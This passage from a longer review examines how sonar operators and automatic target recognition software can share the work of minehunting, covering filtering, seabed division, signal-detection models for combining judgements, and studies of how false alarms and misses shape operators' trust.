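The same study also uses the reviewer's confirmations to guide the software's search. Once a person has confirmed a mine, the software can use that mine's appearance under local conditions to look for others, instead of relying on a reference recorded elsewhere. The researchers tested this on recorded images without a human reviewer. They used the known locations of the mines in place of human confirmation, so their simulated reviewer never rejected a real mine or confirmed a stone. In practice, a wrong confirmation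 could lead to more false detections, because the software would search for objects that resemble the stone.

### A filter that reads the reviewer's brain activity

Barngrover's experiment is the most detailed one with a sonar filter. Its second stage used volunteers' brain activity instead of a spoken or written decision. The volunteers wore a headset and viewed five images per second, as in the test on unfiltered images, but each image was a small cut-out around one of the software's alarms. A program turned the brain signals into an "interest score" for each cut-out, and those with a high enough score counted as mines.

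Nineteen people from a university and a Navy research centre took part across all the experiments. Brain signals differ from person to person, so each volunteer began with a calibration session of 25 blocks of 100 cut-outs, each block with four mines. Barngrover kept mines at about 4 per cent of the images in the main experiment too, because people's attention drops when targets are too rare or too common. At the stricter settings, the software had removed so many false alarms that Barngrover had to add thousands of images of empty seabed to keep that proportion.

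| Neighbouring windows required | Mines shown | False alarms shown | Filler images | Volunteers | Result against the software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 4,238 | 0 | 13 | Software more accurate overall than any volunteer |
| 2 | 143 | 727 | 2,580 | 6 | One volunteer better, a couple of others better at some thresholds |
| 4 | 134 | 281 | 2,985 | 5 | About equal on average, two volunteers much better |

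A navy needs only one threshold, whereas the ROC curve behind the apparent failure in the top row covers many. At a threshold that kept the hit rate high, the volunteers removed some of the false alarms, and the best volunteer removed about a third. That person would be useful as a second stage after a liberal ATR, but would do badly if asked to be much stricter.

The volunteers did best when the software filtered most strictly, but it's hard to say why. The five people in the bottom row took part in neither of the other two experiments, so they may have been better at the task. Filler images also complicate the result. At that setting, the real cut-outs would have taken less than a minute and a half to show, and the filler stretched this to about 11 minutes. That is still very little time for 450 sonar images. But this method of reading the reviewer's response needs a long list with few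 mines, and a filter that works well shortens the list by removing most of the images without mines.

Barngrover then added a third stage, in which software again made the final decision. A new program took 34 measurements of each cut-out together with the interest scores of five or six volunteers, and learned from half of the 450 images how to weigh them. On the other half, it did better than both the original software and the best single volunteer. This reverses Allen and Kessel's advanced-sensor strategy, since people serve as the sensor and the machine classifies what they detect. But the comparison doesn't show how much the volunteers contributed, because the new program had extra training as well as extra viewers. A fair comparison would have been with the same program without the brain signals. The method also required five or six people to view every image, and a navy short of operators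 is unlikely to spare them.

### Dividing the seabed

Filters and parallel searches treat every contact alike. A navy could instead assign the ATR the areas of seabed where it performs well and the operator the rest. The navy could divide these areas using a map of the seabed, so nobody would have to look at a contact before deciding whether the ATR or the operator should judge it.

One way to make such a map is to calculate the lacunarity of the sonar image, a measure of how patchy it is. A program slides a small window across the image and adds up the brightness inside it at each position. If S is that total, then

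lacunarity = mean of S² / (mean of S)² = 1 + variance of S / (mean of S)².

On smooth mud the total hardly changes from one position to the next, so the lacunarity is close to 1. If ripples make the total alternate between 50 and 150, the mean is 100, the variance is 2,500 and the lacunarity is 1.25. Researchers had already used lacunarity on radar and laser images, and on sonar images to pick out unusual objects. Williams showed that it can also describe the seabed itself, and that a computer can calculate it quickly.

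Tellez (2019), in *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, used a lacunarity map to split sidescan and synthetic aperture images between expert operators and classification algorithms. The map showed how easy or difficult it was to recognise objects in each part of the seabed. The images came from mine countermeasures exercises between two sandbanks on the Belgian continental shelf. Tellez concluded that operators should be an integral part of the process and that the algorithms could extend and complement their work. This study is more relevant to minehunting than most of the evidence because the operators were experts and the images came from real exercises.

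*Underwater threat recognition* (Lopera Tellez, 2019), a follow-up by the same researcher, compared several strategies on images from the same shelf, taking into account resolution as well as seabed. It sorted the images into those with pixels of up to 5 centimetres, of 5 to 10, and of more than 10. A mine half a metre across spans at least ten pixels in the sharpest group and fewer than five in the coarsest, where neither a person nor a program can make out much of its shape. The study again favoured mixed teams. Both resolution and seabed are known before anyone starts reading the images, so a navy could plan the division in advance.

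To see what such a division might gain, suppose that 600 of the 1,000 contacts in the earlier example, including 6 mines, lie on easy seabed, and the other 400, including 4 mines, lie on rough seabed. The ATR has a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on the easy seabed, and rates of 96.5 and 42.5 per cent on the rough. Its overall rates are still 98 and 20 per cent, but about 85 per cent of its false alarms now come from the rough seabed. For simplicity, the operator is assumed to perform equally well on both.

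If the ATR classifies contacts on the easy seabed and the operator classifies those on the rough seabed, the pair reports 9.5 mines and 69 false alarms, and the operator examines 400 contacts. This division finds more mines than the filter and raises far fewer false alarms than the parallel search. On the rough seabed, the operator finds slightly fewer mines than the ATR would have (3.6 instead of 3.9) but raises 40 false alarms instead of 168. "Difficult" therefore has to mean difficult for the ATR compared with the operator. Handing over seabed where both perform poorly adds to the operator's workload without improving the results.

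The weakness of this arrangement is that either the operator or the software assesses each contact, but not both. A map of ripples and rocks doesn't show what kind of mine an enemy has laid, and an unfamiliar mine may lie on flat sand. Zhang's detector mistook about half of one group of cylinders for empty seabed, which shows how badly software can do on objects it has rarely seen. If the search were divided by seabed, no operator would look at those images. The arrangement is therefore less suited to the opening days of a war than to large surveys in home waters, where a navy knows the bottom and has plenty of local images to test its software on.

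### Leaving the doubtful cases to the operator

Another way to divide the work is by ATR score. The software discards contacts that score below a low threshold, reports those above a high threshold as mine-like, and passes the rest to the operator. The only difference from a filter is that the operator cannot reject the ATR's highest-scoring alarms.

Suppose the low threshold is the one from the example, and the high threshold catches 60 per cent of the mines and 1 per cent of the harmless objects. The ATR then reports 6 mines and about 10 false alarms by itself. The operator examines 192 doubtful contacts, which include 3.8 mines on average, and accepts 3.4 of those mines along with 19 harmless objects. Together they report 9.4 mines and 29 false alarms.

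Compared with the filter, this arrangement finds 0.6 more mines and raises 9 more false alarms. It saves the operator only 16 contacts, because a filter's workload is mostly doubtful contacts anyway. The extra mines are partly an effect of assuming independence. They are the 10 per cent of the ATR's 6 most obvious finds that the operator is assumed to reject, but a real operator would probably recognise most of them too.

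A given score also has to mean the same thing at every site. A network trained on one bay's sand may give confident scores to the wrong objects in another, and under this arrangement the operator doesn't review the decisions where the software is confident. If a navy wants to save labour this way, it is safer to let the ATR accept clear mines than to let it reject more contacts, because an extra inspection after a false alarm is tolerable, while a mine with a very low score is missed, as with any filter.

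### Comparing arrangements at sea

A fair comparison has to count the operator's effort as well as the mines found, since almost any arrangement looks good if people can spend unlimited time on it. In *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014) had people act as operators on images from a real mine-search exercise at sea, and measured recognition performance against human effort for several divisions of labour between people and computers. Unlike a single hit rate, these measurements show a commander how much another hour of reading images would improve recognition under each arrangement.

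Williams and colleagues, at NATO's maritime research centre in Italy, concluded that navies could adopt their strategies immediately in systems without automation, at little cost or risk and with potentially significant gains. They also expected this to make later, more automated systems easier to accept, which is plausible because operators who have seen software do well on a limited job have some reason to let it do more. Bad early experience could just as easily make operators less willing to accept automation.

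Navies are now buying equipment that will require them to decide how to divide the search between operators and software. In November 2026 the defence company Thales announced a US Navy contract worth $53.9 million for two remote minehunting modules, each with a towed synthetic aperture sonar and ATR. Sánchez reports that the company will deliver both by 2029 and could supply more until 2039. The same month, Thales and the shipbuilder HII announced a demonstration in which an underwater vehicle located possible mines with its sonar, Thales software analysed them and a disposal craft provided the means to destroy the one identified. Sánchez gives no figures for how well operators and the software performed together.

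The sonar on the new modules takes several views of each object, which could help a reviewer reject rocks, since a boulder that looks like a mine from one side may not from another. But the extra views produce more imagery, which makes it tempting to show operators only what the ATR software has marked. If the Navy filters the imagery this way, its crews will need another method for finding the mines the software misses.

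## Combining two judgements about the same object

When an operator and an ATR have both judged a contact, somebody has to combine their judgements into one decision. Filters and parallel searches do this with fixed rules that ignore how confident each judgement was. An operator's "no" counts the same whether they almost called the contact a mine or never considered it. Signal detection theory shows how much a crew could gain by taking confidence into account, but people in experiments have gained much less.

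Suppose the operator and the ATR are both unbiased, each has a d′ of 2, and half the contacts are mines. Each is then right about 84 per cent of the time, on both mines and harmless objects. The ATR that Knocton and colleagues simulated was about as good. The example also makes three assumptions that are not quite true at sea: the operator and the ATR err independently, a miss is no worse than a false alarm, and the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for mines and harmless objects.

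If both answer only yes or no, merging their answers doesn't improve accuracy. They agree on 73 per cent of contacts, and are then right 97 per cent of the time. On the other 27 per cent one of them is wrong, but the crew can't tell which, because both are equally accurate. A coin toss gets half of those cases right, so overall accuracy is 84 per cent, the same as for either one alone. To do better, the crew has to know how strong the evidence was behind at least one of the answers.

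### When both give graded evidence

Let x₁ be the strength of the operator's evidence on a contact and x₂ the strength of the ATR's, both in standard deviations. Each averages +d′/2 for mines and −d′/2 for harmless objects. The best way to weigh a piece of evidence is to ask how much more likely it would be if the contact were a mine. For these bell curves, the logarithm of that ratio is d′ times x. When errors are independent, the logarithms add:

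L = d′₁x₁ + d′₂x₂.

The average of L is higher for mines than for harmless objects by d′₁² + d′₂², and its standard deviation is the square root of the same sum. Dividing one by the other gives the sensitivity of the ideal team:

d′(team) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

In the example this is 2.83, and the team is right 92 per cent of the time. Merging the two judgements halves the error rate, from 16 per cent to 8.

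The ideal rule weights each opinion in proportion to its d′, but a crew could get close without knowing the exact weights. A plain average of the two readings has a d′ of (d′₁ + d′₂)/√2. If the ATR has a d′ of 3 and the operator 2, the average gives 3.54, against an ideal of 3.61. If the operator's d′ is only 1, the average gives 2.83, which is below the ATR's 3, and the crew would do better to leave the decision to the ATR. A crew therefore needs to know roughly how good the operator and the ATR are, and above all whether one is far worse than the other. It also needs both opinions as numbers on a comparable scale, but an operator normally just marks a contact or moves on.

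### When they make the same mistakes

The formula changes if the operator and the ATR tend to find the same mines faint and the same rocks suspicious. With ρ as the correlation between their evidence on contacts of the same kind, the ideal becomes

d′(team) = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)].

An expression of this form appears in Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, who used it to work out when a person and an image classifier make a better pair than two people or two classifiers. For two detectors with a d′ of 2 each, the gain shrinks quickly:

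| Correlation | Ideal team d′ | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 2.39 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 2.17 | 86% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 84% |

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the correlations by having 145 people and five neural networks sort noisy photographs into 16 classes, such as bears, boats and ovens. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. If the correlations were similar for sonar images, an ATR would be a better second reader than another operator of equal skill. They may not be, since half-buried mines are hard for both operators and ATRs.

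When two detectors differ in skill, the weaker one adds nothing if the correlation between their evidence equals the weaker detector's d′ divided by the stronger one's. For example, an operator with a d′ of 1.5 could not improve on an ATR with a d′ of 3 if their evidence had a correlation of 0.5.

People also tend to overlook it when their judgement and the AI's draw on the same information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, modelled this as correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's recommendation as independent of their own judgement. In the example, two independent detectors that agree are right 97 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, they agree more often but are right only 90 per cent of the time when they do. An operator who assumed that the ATR's errors were independent of their own would therefore be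 wrong about three times as often as expected when the two agreed.

### When the ATR only raises an alarm

Most displays either draw a box around a contact or don't, so the ATR gives the operator only a yes or no. The operator can still use graded evidence of their own. The ideal operator needs less of that evidence to report a mine when the ATR has raised an alarm, and more when it hasn't. Robinson and Sorkin described this strategy in 1985 as the contingent criterion model.

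How far to shift depends on how much the alarm changes the odds. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, gives the steps. The operator starts with the odds against a mine, given what the ATR did:

β = (probability of no mine) / (probability of a mine).

The best cutoff lies ln(β)/d′ standard deviations from the neutral point, where d′ is the operator's own sensitivity. In the example, 84 per cent of alarms are mines, so after an alarm β is 0.19 and the best cutoff is 0.83 standard deviations below neutral, which means the operator needs less evidence to say "mine". When the detector stays silent, the best cutoff is the same distance above neutral.

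With these cutoffs, the operator accepts 97 per cent of the mines the ATR marked and 43 per cent of its false alarms. Among unmarked contacts, the operator finds 57 per cent of the mines and wrongly reports 3 per cent of the harmless objects. The team is right 90 per cent of the time, with a d′ of 2.60. Reducing the ATR's graded score to a yes or no lowers accuracy by only two percentage points. The supplement also quotes a shortcut by Meyer and Kuchar, √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3d′₁d′₂), which gives 2.61 here. The formula assumes an alarm threshold chosen to suit the team.

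The same calculation gives bad cutoffs at sea unless it accounts for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one contact in a hundred is a mine, the rule that makes the fewest errors would report only 27 per cent of the mines, because calling a contact harmless is nearly always right. Multiplying β by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss corrects this. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cutoffs return to those of the balanced example. A crew rarely knows either the base rate or how much worse a miss is, so it can't calculate its best cutoffs, but it can still be more willing to accept a contact after an alarm than without one.

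Team performance also depends on the alarm's threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a person and an automatic monitor watching partly correlated noisy signals. The team did not perform best at the threshold designers usually choose, which is the one where the alarm performs best by itself. Team performance depended heavily on how well the threshold suited the person's way of monitoring, and Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload.

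Suppose an operator has time to check only the contacts marked by the automatic target recognition (ATR) system. With the unbiased ATR, the team is right at best 87 per cent of the time. Lowering the ATR's threshold by half a standard deviation reduces its own accuracy from 84 to 81 per cent but raises the team's to 89 per cent. This is because the operator can reject many of the extra false alarms but can't recover an unmarked mine. A busier operator might not manage the extra checks, so the best threshold depends on the operator and how much time they have.

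### How far people fall short

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments with 113 adults recruited from an Australian university to measure how close people come to these ideals. Participants judged whether images of random dots contained more orange or more blue, and the true split was about 52 to 48. In half the main trials, they received advice from an automated aid that had a d′ of 3 and was right 93 per cent of the time. The researchers told participants how accurate the aid was, let them practise with it and told them after every image whether they had been right.

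Participants were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and about 90 per cent with the aid. They would have reached 93 per cent by copying it. Bartlett and McCarley compared each person's aided d′ with what several ways of combining the two opinions would have produced, and pooled the three experiments:

| Way of combining | d′ compared with participants' actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Ideal merging of graded evidence | 1.00 higher |
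| Ideal use of a yes-or-no answer | 0.69 higher |
| Report orange if either one does | 0.46 higher |
| Leave every decision to the better of the two | 0.29 higher |
| When they disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | 0.11 higher |
| When they disagree, toss a coin | 0.27 lower |

The closest match was probability matching, but participants don't seem to have used it. In probability matching, a person defers to the aid as often as the aid is right, here on 93 per cent of disagreements. This is inefficient because it ignores which disagreements the aid is likely to be right about. It would have required participants to shift their criterion towards the aid's answer far more than they did. They more likely used the contingent criterion strategy but shifted too little, by about 0.54 and 0.60 where the ideal was 1.19. A model in which each person defers at a fixed rate fitted the data equally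 well, but only if those rates were spread evenly from never to always, which Bartlett and McCarley thought less plausible.

Showing people how strong the aid's evidence was did not help. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments where it displayed this strength as a number, and by 0.55 in the one where it displayed only a colour. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either. Participants could have used a simple rule, such as deferring to the aid when the number was high and otherwise relying on their own judgement, but they apparently ignored the number. Bartlett and McCarley later varied how the aid presented its advice in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*.

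Judging coloured dots is very different from reading sonar, and none of the participants in the experiments was an expert. In some respects, though, their task was easier than a minehunting crew's, because they knew the aid's accuracy, received the correct answer within seconds and saw each colour equally often. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, also found that people used an aid poorly when they had to search for a target, so the shortfall is not limited to tasks with dots.

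In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time. Only the 85 and 96 per cent aids improved people's sensitivity, yet people came closer to ideal performance as the aid got worse. Bartlett's doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), explains that this was because the ideal way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it. Someone with an unaided sensitivity (d′) of 2 could reach at most 2.06 with the 60 per cent aid. A navy that measured only how close its operators came to the ideal might therefore wrongly conclude that they perform best with the least accurate aid.

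### When a pair beats its better member

In the dot experiments the aid was better than nearly all the people, so overruling it risked a large loss of accuracy. Deza compared stronger and weaker searchers using the same detector. The 120 observers looked for people carrying weapons in computer-generated outdoor scenes, and the detector, with a d′ of 2.78, drew red boxes around suspected targets and blue ones around everyone else. Observers who found more targets than the detector had an average d′ of 2.84 alone and 3.13 with it. The others averaged 2.42 alone and 2.62 with it, which was still below the detector's own score.

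The gains are uncertain, because Deza found no significant difference in d′ between people who had the detector in their second session and people who did not. The study is better evidence that weak searchers fail to match a good detector than that strong searchers surpass it.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern in a much larger body of work, pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared results across unlike tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations. On average, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better (g = −0.23). The shortfall was 0.27 for decisions between fixed options, such as classifying a contact. Pairs outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell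 short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one of those experiments, people classified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, an AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In an experiment of the same design on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

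Shifting the criterion too little would produce much the same result even without that skill. If a person with a d′ of 3 works with an alarm with a d′ of 2, and shifts only half as far as is ideal, the pair is right 95 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for the person alone. If the d′ values are swapped, the same half-shift leaves the pair very slightly less accurate than the alarm alone. Giving the AI too little weight reduces the pair's accuracy only slightly when the AI is the weaker partner, but more when it is the stronger.

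In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find, read and code the studies. From 420 papers they obtained 1,955 comparisons with people alone, and human-AI pairs again did better (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Pairs that divided the work did better, which supports the kinds of division that navies have tried, although the researchers call this finding exploratory. The analysis covers only generative AI and excludes simple classifiers, so the 2024 result is probably closer to what happens with ATR.

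The researchers in these comparisons also picked the better member after seeing the results. A crew arriving at an unfamiliar stretch of seabed doesn't know whether its operator or its ATR will do better there, so using the pair may still be sensible even if it does slightly worse than the better member.

Most of the experiments also give people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the right answer. Only ten included feedback, and in those the human-AI pairs did somewhat better relative to the better member of the pair (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. None of the studies varied feedback within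 a single experiment, so something else about those ten may explain the result. Feedback is evidently not enough, since Bartlett and McCarley gave it on every trial and people still did worse than the aid.

Minehunting crews get feedback on only some of their decisions. A diver or vehicle may reveal that a reported contact was a rock, but nobody visits the contacts that the operator and the automatic target recognition (ATR) software both dismissed. Crews therefore learn about false alarms much faster than about misses.

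Discussion with the AI might help where feedback is missing. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked interactively with an AI, and gained even on problems the AI could not solve alone. With one-way advice, teams gained nothing where the AI was wrong. A box on a sonar image is one-way advice because the operator can't ask why it is there.

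### Letting a computer do the merging

If people merge opinions badly, a program could do it for them. The operator would judge the contact without seeing the ATR's score, and the program would combine the two judgements. Steyvers and colleagues built such a program for people and neural networks classifying images. It uses images with known answers to learn how reliable each party's confidence is and how strongly their errors correlate. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the networks supplied a probability for every class.

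On the noisiest photographs, the merged answers were right 64 per cent of the time when the program used only the chosen labels. Adding both confidence ratings and a correction for each party's habitual mistakes raised this to 75 per cent. The networks' confidence contributed more than the people's, perhaps because it covered all 16 classes. A person combined with a network beat both two people and two networks only when the person and the network were fairly similar in accuracy.

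Combining judgements in this way has also worked in medicine. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers combined more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors and AI systems had made from written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone because the two made different errors.

In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers combine a model's probabilities with a person's plain answer, so operators would not have to rate their confidence. Suppose the ATR gives a contact a 5 per cent chance of being a mine, and the operator reports 84 per cent of mines and 16 per cent of harmless objects as mines. If the operator says "mine", the odds rise by a factor of 0.84/0.16 and the chance becomes about 22 per cent; if the operator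 says "no mine", it falls to 1 per cent. The crew can then decide how large a chance justifies sending a vehicle.

Combining two judgements by confidence works only if the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in twenty contacts scored at 5 per cent is a mine. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) lists two requirements for a team to outperform its members: calibrated confidence and members who make different errors. Calibration may not carry over to a new site, and when mines are rare, a small error in the score can greatly change the number of inspections.

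An ATR's confidence score can also be a poor guide when the operator disagrees with it, which is when the crew most needs the score. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. The teams did better than people or AI alone, but when players and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. A score can look informative across all contacts because it is high on the easy ones, where the operator needed no help. A navy should therefore test its ATR's scores separately on the contacts where operators disagree with the ATR.

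Such a test requires known answers, which a crew could collect in exercises with practice mines. With 50 mines, an operator's measured hit rate of 84 per cent would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and the overlap between the operator's misses and the ATR's is even harder to measure. If each misses 16 per cent of the mines independently, they should have about one miss in common. If their evidence has a correlation of 0.7, they should have about four. The crew would have to judge from a difference of about three mines whether the ATR adds independent evidence or mostly duplicates the operator's.

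## How false alarms and misses change what operators do

Operators may or may not correct an ATR's errors, but they also learn from them. After enough false alarms, an operator may check alarms slowly or stop checking them. An operator who discovers that the ATR has missed a mine may go back to searching every image. Whoever sets the ATR's threshold decides which kind of error the operator will encounter more often.

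Designers usually set the threshold low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and gives it as the reason false alarms are so common in work where safety matters. Among 10,000 contacts that include 100 mines, the liberal ATR that Knocton and colleagues simulated would find 12 more mines than the strict one, but raise 1,188 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra mine. If a vehicle spent half an hour inspecting each false alarm, that would add about 50 hours of inspection per extra mine. A navy may well accept that in a channel its ships have to use, and the inspections take much less time if operators can reject most of the false alarms from the image.

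This reasoning assumes that operators respond to alarms the same way at both settings. They may not, because people who have experienced many false alarms sometimes respond late to true ones or ignore them. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

### Alarms and silences

Joachim Meyer argued in 2001 and 2004 that false alarms and misses affect different habits. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) explains that false alarms weaken compliance, because people learn that alarms are often false, while misses weaken reliance on silence, so people go back to watching the raw data themselves.

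A perfectly rational operator would judge how far to trust the ATR's alarms separately from how far to trust its unmarked images. When half the images contain a mine, the strict ATR is right about 87 per cent of the images it marks and 80 per cent of those it leaves unmarked. At the liberal setting, the figures are 79 and 88 per cent. An operator who knew that a navy had switched from strict to liberal should therefore check alarms a little more carefully and unmarked images a little less carefully.

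Onnasch and colleagues tested the effect of misses on 65 engineering students, who monitored engine gauges while doing two other tasks. Four groups had an alarm that never gave a false warning but caught only 69, 75, 88 or 94 per cent of the failures, depending on the group. All four did better on the gauges than a group without an alarm. But the group with the least reliable alarm had to give the gauges more attention and did worse on one of the other tasks. An ATR's misses might likewise take up a minehunting crew's time, even if the operator finds the mines it missed.

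*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) is the best-known test of whether false alarms and misses have separate effects. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and participants had to press a key when it did. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. The researchers told these groups whether the aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it would make.

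| Aid | Its errors in 80 trials | Participants' d′ | Response time to failures the aid announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.91 s (the same trials, with no aid) |
| Perfect | None | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.37 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 s |

Misses had the effect that Meyer's distinction predicts. Participants with the miss-prone aid always agreed with its alarms, and responded to them as quickly as people with a perfect aid did. But they kept watching the gauge, and when the aid wrongly stayed silent, they accepted its silence only 5 per cent of the time.

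False alarms slowed people's responses to true alarms, as expected, and also seem to have made people rely less on the aid when it was silent. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so participants could have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. Yet in the seconds before any alert, their average error in following the target was 243, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect aid and 131 in the group with no aid. Dixon and colleagues concluded that participants were still checking the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had already seen signs of this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking study in which frequent false alarms drew people's eyes to the gauges, even though only misses should have done so.

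The 2006 experiment provides weaker evidence than its influence suggests. Each group had eight people, and the false-alarm-prone aid was correctly silent on only eight trials per person. Participants agreed with it on 92 per cent of those trials, almost exactly as often as people agreed with the perfect aid when it was silent. The case for weaker reliance on silence therefore depends on the joystick task, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that so many spoken alerts may have disrupted that task directly. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports the opposite effect in student pilots, who complied less with a traffic warning as it became more prone to false alarms but did better at their other task.

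Other laboratories have nonetheless found the same asymmetry, which has two main explanations. One is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. A minehunting crew, for example, soon learns that an alarm was false but may never learn of a miss. The other is that people dread overlooking something dangerous, so any sign that a system is unreliable makes them less willing to trust it when it gives no alarm.

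Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tried to test the second explanation by letting people look again. They showed 72 students a blurred grid of digits for one second, along with a cue indicating whether it contained a 3. Participants gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 2 points to see the grid for another three seconds. Some believed they were screening for cancer, and others believed they were sorting two kinds of tissue.

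Students looked again more often when they believed they were screening for cancer, and more often after "no target" than after "target". This was true even when both cues were right 80 per cent of the time, which fits the idea that people are especially afraid of missing something. When the cue was prone to false alarms, the students who thought they were looking for cancer often rechecked after both answers. This looks like the asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues found, but the statistical test for it was not significant.

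Being able to look again gives people an alternative to ignoring a doubtful alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer note that in earlier studies where people could do this, they checked most of the alarms from an unreliable system. An operator reading recorded sonar images can look again whenever there is time.

### An experiment with simulated mines

Knocton and colleagues tested whether such effects occur when people search sonar images. Their 70 participants averaged about 20 years old and had no minehunting experience. They played a naval commander about to sail into uncharted waters. The researchers added synthetic mines to sonar images of the seabed. To make each mine's highlight and shadow look natural, they measured the noise in the image and applied it to an ideal picture of a mine. Participants clicked on the mine or on a box labelled "NO MINE". In some blocks, the ATR drew a rectangle around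 anything it classified as a mine.

After a training block with feedback, participants completed two blocks of 50 images without the ATR and two blocks of 100 with it, one at each setting. The ATR was equally accurate at both settings, so only the mix of errors changed. The researchers told one randomly chosen group the false-alarm rate before each aided block and left the other group to work it out. Nobody received feedback after training.

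The group that was supposed to know the false-alarm rate heard a misleading figure. The script gave false alarms on 12 or 24 per cent "of the trials", but these are percentages of the images without mines, equivalent to 6 and 12 per cent of all images. The printed script also seems to pair the higher false-alarm rate with fewer mines detected, when it should go with more, though the paper may just list the alternatives in the wrong order.

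Participants were right 70 per cent of the time in the first unaided block and 84 per cent in the second, so they were still learning during the first. With the ATR they scored 81 per cent at the strict setting and 82 per cent at the liberal one. They would have scored 83 per cent by accepting every rectangle and nothing else. An ideal operator of their skill, working with an equally good ATR that made independent errors, would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. Participants' sensitivity and their confidence in their own ability were both significantly lower with the liberal ATR than in the second unaided block.

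Telling people the false-alarm rate kept their criterion steadier. In the uninformed group, the criterion fell from 1.12 with the strict ATR to 1.01 with the liberal one, so people were more willing to report a mine when using the liberal ATR. In the informed group, it fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. Knocton and colleagues consider the steadier criterion an advantage because the share of images with mines had not changed.

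This advantage is hard to judge from a single criterion for all images. A good operator should need less evidence to report a mine after an alarm than without one. To see whether participants did this, the researchers would have had to calculate the criterion separately for marked and unmarked images. The criterion values are also surprisingly strict. Combined with accuracies just above 80 per cent, they imply that participants found only about two-thirds of the mines and raised almost no false alarms. Knocton and colleagues don't report hit rates, but if this estimate is right, participants must have rejected many correct alarms, since the ATR marked 78 or 90 per cent of the mines.

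The informed group also trusted the ATR more, but the difference was modest and only just statistically significant. The false-alarm rate did not significantly affect trust in either group, and a later mine-detection experiment with both a human and an automated adviser also found no effect on trust in the automation. Without feedback, novices may have been unable to tell which alarms were false. The liberal ATR also produced only six more false alarms in 100 images than the other setting, and it offset these with six fewer misses. Trained operators would recognise more of the errors, as Knocton and colleagues point out, so they might respond more strongly.

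Knocton and colleagues, however, write in their conclusion that false alarms reduced the trust of uninformed users. Their results show no such effect, and in the next sentence of the conclusion they write that the change in the ATR's criterion did not affect trust. They also recommend telling operators the false-alarm rate to encourage more appropriate reliance. The experiment supports the narrower claim that telling people the rate raises their trust and steadies their own criterion. It did not make participants significantly better at finding mines, so the extra trust had no demonstrated benefit.

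### When performance changes more than trust

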